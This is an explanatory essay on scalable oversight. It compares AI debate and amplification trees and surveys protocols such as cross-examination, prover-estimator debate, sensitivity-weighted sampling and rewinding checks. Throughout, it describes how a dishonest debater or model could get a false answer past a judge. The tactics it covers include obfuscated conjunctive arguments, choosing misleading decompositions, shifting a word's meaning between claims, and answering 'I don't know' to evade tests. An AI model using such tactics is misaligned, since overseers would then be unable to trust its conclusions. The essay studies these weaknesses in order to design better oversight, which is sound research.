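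A worker could answer a million questions, 1,000 on each of 1,000 subjects, with 99.9% confidence in each answer. If it got 1,000 wrong, it would be perfectly calibrated. If those mistakes were scattered at random, a 500-leaf tree on any subject would have a 61% chance of containing none. But all 1,000 mistakes could be in one subject, such as how water flows through old pipes. Every leaf in a tree about old pipes would then be false, while trees on the other 999 subjects would have no false leaves. The worker would be 99.9% confident in every leaf, wherever the mistakes were.

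Testing calibration separately for each subject would expose this, as long as someone had enough right answers in that subject to compare against. Engineers could get those answers for old pipes by measuring the flow. Getting them is much harder in subjects where nobody can tell whether an answer is right, which are the subjects where people would most need the tree.

Some faults give no worker any reason for doubt. The two helpers who both counted the number 5, and Ought's judges who saw only a misleading quote from a film review, gave sensible answers based on what they saw. Reporting what they did not know would not have pointed to the fault.

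## How the problem differs from its form in debate

A debater can win by finding a flaw in the other side's case, so it has a reason to question even statements that look sensible, while a worker in amplification has no such reason to question a sensible answer from a helper. Debate and amplification also differ in where faults come from and who knows about them.

| | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
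| Who introduces the fault? | Usually a debater defending a false answer | A worker who is trying to help |
| Who looks for it? | An opponent who wins by exposing it | Nobody, unless the designers give someone the job |
| How much of the tree do the participants work through? | One path, which the debaters choose | Every node, though each worker sees very few |
| Must a good decomposition exist, or must someone also find it? | For ideal debaters, it only has to exist | The workers have to find it |
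| Who knows that the conclusion is false? | Both debaters | Possibly nobody |

When amplification works through a whole conjunctive tree, a careless mistake anywhere in it spoils the result. In a debate, a careless mistake away from the chosen path does no harm, but the debaters can miss a fault if they choose the wrong path.

In a summary of a series of posts on factored cognition, Rohin Shah distinguished between whether a good decomposition exists and whether it can be found. Ideal debate works if every question has some tree that supports the right answer and whose leaves the judge can verify. HCH also needs its workers to find the splits in that tree. It would be similar to ideal debate if it could ask an oracle, an imaginary source that is always right, which split to make at each node. The posts express doubt that HCH would find good splits for very hard questions, and moderate optimism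 about debate. Shah was more hopeful about very large trees.

The contrast is weaker for real debaters because they have limited computing power and also have to find their arguments, although training at least rewards them for doing so.

### One program in both schemes

In amplification, unlike in debate, no participant gains by hiding an error or by pointing one out. The first difference can make amplification seem safer than debate, and the second can make it seem more vulnerable. Which argument is stronger depends on what the model knows and how often honest workers make mistakes.

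Suppose a company wants to know whether customers of its web shop can read each other's invoices. The shop's program has 1,000 functions (blocks of code that each do one job), and one of them has a security hole. In the amplified system, the worker at the top asks a different helper about each function. All 1,000 report that their function is safe, including the one who overlooked the hole, and the worker tells the company that the invoices are safe.

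In a debate, one system argues that the invoices are safe and offers the same 1,000 claims as support, while its opponent argues that the invoices aren't safe.

| What the model knows about the hole | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Which function it is in | The opponent points to it, and the judge reads one function | The helper reports it, if it is visible in that function alone |
| That it exists, because a customer complained, but not where | The opponent can mention the complaint but can't locate the hole | The complaint comes up only if some worker asks about complaints |
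| Nothing | The opponent can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right function | Nobody objects |

Debate does better in the first case if spotting the hole requires knowledge of the rest of the program, which a debater can read and a helper can't. The second case is an obfuscated argument, but the judge at least hears that there is some reason for doubt. In the third case, an opponent hardly helps.

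The argument for amplification is that bad splits should arise less often than in debate. Suppose that 1% of the reasonable-looking ways to split the question would hide the hole. A helpful worker who picks one at random will pick a bad one 1% of the time, although a worker who keeps looking for the most convincing split may do worse. A debater who has to defend "safe" and can recognise a misleading split will choose one every time. If opponents expose 90% of these, the judge still gets a wrong answer in 10% of such debates, ten times as often as the company gets one from the amplified system.

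In this example, opponents would have to expose more than 99% of the misleading splits for debate to be the safer scheme. On a harder question, where half of all reasonable-looking splits are bad, exposing just over half would be enough. Opponents are therefore most valuable where honest workers often choose bad splits on their own. Training should also teach debaters to lie less if they usually lose when they lie.

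### Asking what a word meant

Now suppose that the fault is in the meaning of a word. The case for the web shop's safety rests on two claims:

- The invoice function receives only checked account numbers.
- If it receives only checked account numbers, customers see only their own invoices.

If "checked" means the number is the right length, only the first claim is true. If it means the number belongs to the customer who is logged in, only the second is true.

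Barnes and Christiano added *cross-examination* to debate to deal with such shifts. The organisers save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate went on to follow, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. If the debater sticks to one meaning, one of its claims is false and the opponent can attack that claim. If it changes the meaning, the opponent can quote the conflicting answers to the judge. Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano suggested questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

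The designers of a cooperative tree could save copies of its workers just as easily. But in a tree, the two claims about account numbers would come from different helpers. Each could use "checked" consistently, so questioning either one alone would not expose a contradiction. Somebody would have to question both and compare their answers, and nobody has a reason to suspect this particular pair. With 1,000 answers there are 499,500 pairs, and in any of them a word might change meaning from one answer to the other. A debater has a reason to look for such a word because finding one can win the debate.

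### What limited debaters can settle

Cross-examination doesn't help a debater who has no idea what to ask about. The first theoretical results on debate avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with little time could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though it may need an astronomical number of steps.

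With cross-examination, Barnes and Christiano extended this result to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose answers have exponentially long proofs. They didn't expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped a model's own concepts could stand in for an argument that would be exponentially long in human terms, and that the debaters could explain only the disputed parts to the judge.

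Obfuscated arguments convinced Barnes and Christiano that this was too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters can take only a moderate number of steps, people can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. Each of these conclusions can be supported by a written argument of moderate length, which a checker can verify in moderate time with the help of coin tosses. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument.

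A reader asked whether debaters could do that, then quote weak passages from each other's texts. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she imagined running debate in practice, but that it doesn't reach beyond MA. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe an earlier protocol of theirs that takes this approach. A debater defending a piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, and the opponent would challenge a single step. This saves the judge a lot of time, but the debater still has to write everything down.

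Amplification has a similar limit, because a huge tree isn't trustworthy if one false leaf can make its answer wrong and nobody has the resources to find that leaf.

### When the model answers "I don't know" every time

In their 2024 post on the theory of debate, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving modelled why recursion fails for limited debaters. If the shortcuts that represent an AI system's knowledge return "I don't know" for every large step, a dishonest debater can still write down an answer to each step. The opponent has the same shortcuts, so it can't tell which answer is wrong and has to search the full human argument.

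Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested a way to expose the false claim to knowledge without finding the fault. In the factoring example, the opponent could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of the dishonest debater which ranges contain a factor. The opponent knows the answer, so it can show that the copy cannot solve such problems.

This requires the opponent to make up similar problems with known answers, which isn't always possible. Some cryptographic puzzles are so hard to solve that nobody can produce even one example together with its solution. A commenter also objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" to the made-up problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving had no way to make the protocol work without assuming that the two problems were similarly hard.

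Testing helpers on questions with known answers may suit amplification better than debate. Helpers in a cooperative tree aren't trying to recognise a test, and if one answered "I don't know", the test would have succeeded. The worker who asked a million helpers to look for factors could first give them a number with a known factor. When the helper whose range contained that factor reported finding nothing, the worker would learn that "no factor found" is very weak evidence that there is none. This doesn't require an opponent, but someone has to think of testing that kind of question, and there must be examples with known answers.

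### A prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. In their new protocol, the opponent no longer has to find the fault. It only has to be suitably uncertain about where the fault is. The *prover* argues for an answer, and the *estimator* responds with probabilities:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
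3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judges the claim.

In the last round, the prover's score is proportional to

direction × (truth − estimate)

Here direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Truth is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, the estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the current claim, and the prover scores by predicting whether that probability will be higher or lower than the estimator's previous estimate. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

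Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false answer with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives the first subclaim a 75% probability of being true. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average unless it can find an error in the estimates, whereas in the original form of debate the opponent lost because it couldn't find the false subclaim.

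An honest prover can have trouble with conjunctive arguments, though. Suppose the prover supports a true claim with ten true subclaims, all of which are necessary, and the estimator dishonestly gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. If the subclaims are treated as independent, these estimates imply a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, for the main claim. The estimator is wrong by about 65 percentage points on the main claim but by only 10 on each subclaim. If each subclaim splits into ten more, estimates of 99% are enough to justify the false 90%, and the prover can then show an error of only one percentage point on any of them.

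The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause even smaller errors about the main claim. If no estimate changes by more than ε, the probability of the main claim must satisfy

change in the main claim's probability < ρε, with ρ below 1

The main theorem uses ρ = ½, so with ε = 1%, the main claim of a stable argument can change by at most half a percentage point. Lowering ten necessary subclaims from 100% to 99% lowers the main claim by almost ten points, so that argument isn't stable. If the main claim instead depends on a majority vote of three subclaims, the same reduction in each lowers it by only 0.03 points.

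Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the protocol has *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful, if its argument is stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly. Soundness means that for any prover whose answers are often wrong, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward low, whether or not its argument is stable. If honest arguments are almost always stable and the prover can answer their subclaims, at equilibrium it answers more than 1 − 4ε of questions correctly, or more than 96% when ε is 1%.

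The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one. The procedure that constructs the estimator needs the true answers at every step, which would take exponential computation, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2²ᵠ for q subclaims per split, which is about a million for ten subclaims and a trillion for twenty. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong answer to any particular one.

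Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make an unstable argument stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

### Does this change the outlook for trees?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation also occurs in amplification. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, led to a discussion of how much the protocol helps recursive schemes in general. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for these schemes. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes conjunctive arguments, including proofs in which every step must be correct. She also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in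 the original post on obfuscated arguments. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.

Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked whether Barnes had already assumed that obfuscation threatened only completeness. If most other people had been worried about soundness too, the result should matter a good deal to them. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. People can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they also lose honest arguments that look the same.

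Barnes's standard is more useful for judging trees. The protocol offers a principled way to avoid rewarding bad arguments, but it doesn't let us use honest conjunctive arguments, such as a correct demonstration that the web shop has no security holes.

Barnes said it would be more helpful to have a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know which branch was wrong if there were a fault. The proof behind a primality test would pass, because mathematicians can quickly recognise a false lemma (an intermediate claim in a proof), but the search for a factor would fail. Such a protocol would let people trust some long conjunctive arguments. Another hope is that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, perhaps because most of what debaters know has a compact and stable argument behind it. Irving agreed that this needs more experiments, and thought that most studies since 2020 had been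 too weak to detect the problem.

The guarantee also assumes that the two sides are about equally able. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the fault is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the scheme needs the estimator to know what the prover knows, for example because they are similar models and the estimator can see the prover's context or reasoning. If the prover is a much stronger model, the guarantee fails. The workers in a factored cognition tree are equally able because they are copies of one model, but the design deliberately keeps them from seeing each other's context.

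When another commenter asked about systematic human bias, Irving described debate and amplification as faster ways to evaluate a huge computation that people could in principle carry out in full. One question is whether the full computation would give a safe result despite small errors, and another is whether training produces something close to that computation. If all the human judges share a bias, the full computation may be wrong, and choosing a better path through it may not help.

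### Searching without an opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one of several follow-ups published that year, makes it clearer which parts of debate depend on an opponent's knowledge. It considers a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says 66 papers support the claim but it is false, at least 17 of those papers must not support it. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the lie, without knowing anything about the papers. If the debater says only 50 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could make it false, and the chance falls to one in 50.

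In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent can win immediately by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked. To measure sensitivity, each subclaim is given a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the result has a total weight of at least one. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is called ρ, which is different from the ρ in the stability condition. If errors have changed the result, picking a subclaim in proportion to the weights that give this minimum finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. For 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If all of q subclaims must be true, each gets a weight of one and ρ equals q.

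A single debate over d levels exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table gives the chances for a tree with three levels and 99 subclaims at each node, which has 970,299 leaves.

| How the subclaims combine | ρ | Chance that one debate exposes a wrong answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with a comfortable margin | 4 | At least 1 in 64 | About 190 |
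| All must be true | 99 | As low as 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

This protocol improves on the 2025 one because its guarantee covers each individual question and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. If a checker can learn about the leaves only by asking for human judgements, and no two leaves contain the same question, it needs roughly ρᵈ judgements, even if it can see the whole tree and has an honest assistant. For a conjunctive tree, that is about as many judgements as the tree has leaves. The bound doesn't cover a model that has learned where mistakes are likely, so such knowledge is one possible way around it.

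The opponent in this protocol doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, and the role doesn't have to be adversarial. An inspector of an amplified tree could work out how sensitive each recombination is to its subanswers and sample accordingly. Sensitivity is easy to work out for a majority vote but harder when a worker reads several paragraphs and writes a conclusion. In that case, the inspector could change one subanswer at a time and see whether the conclusion changes, though this would miss errors that matter only in combination. The method also assumes that every subclaim is definitely true or false, so it wouldn't catch the shift in the meaning of "checked".

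In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the opponent. They consider robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgements or database lookups behind them are wrong. In one version, the model first sends a short digital fingerprint of all its answers, so that it can't change them later. The checker then verifies the rest of the computation separately and inspects 2/ε answers at random. If ε is 1%, the checker inspects 200 answers, and if more than 1% of all the answers are wrong, it misses all the wrong ones at most 13.5% of the time. An executed tree doesn't need the fingerprint if it keeps a reliable record. But the checker has to know in advance what computation the model is supposed to perform, while in a tree the workers decide that as they go.

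A distilled model keeps no record, but a checker can question it repeatedly from the same starting point. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets a checker restore a model to the same saved state before each question. The model can't adjust an answer to fit earlier questions unless it has stored something outside that state. This resembles cross-examination, except that the checker chooses questions at random instead of relying on an opponent's suspicions. In an experiment with artificial computations based on recognising handwritten digits, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls to the digit classifier, compared with up to 67 million to run the largest computation directly.

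That method also requires robustness. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this type can work for every computation, and conjunctive computations are the obstacle. For conjunctive trees, an opponent is therefore useful mainly when it knows or suspects something that random sampling would miss, such as the complaint about the web shop.

Designers could add such opponents to a cooperative tree by rewarding some workers for finding faults. These critics would need to see more than one node, or they would miss the same conflicts between branches that the other workers miss. They would also need a penalty for false alarms, since critics rewarded for every objection would object to sound trees too. Even careful critics could say only that something might be wrong if they knew no better than the other workers where to look.
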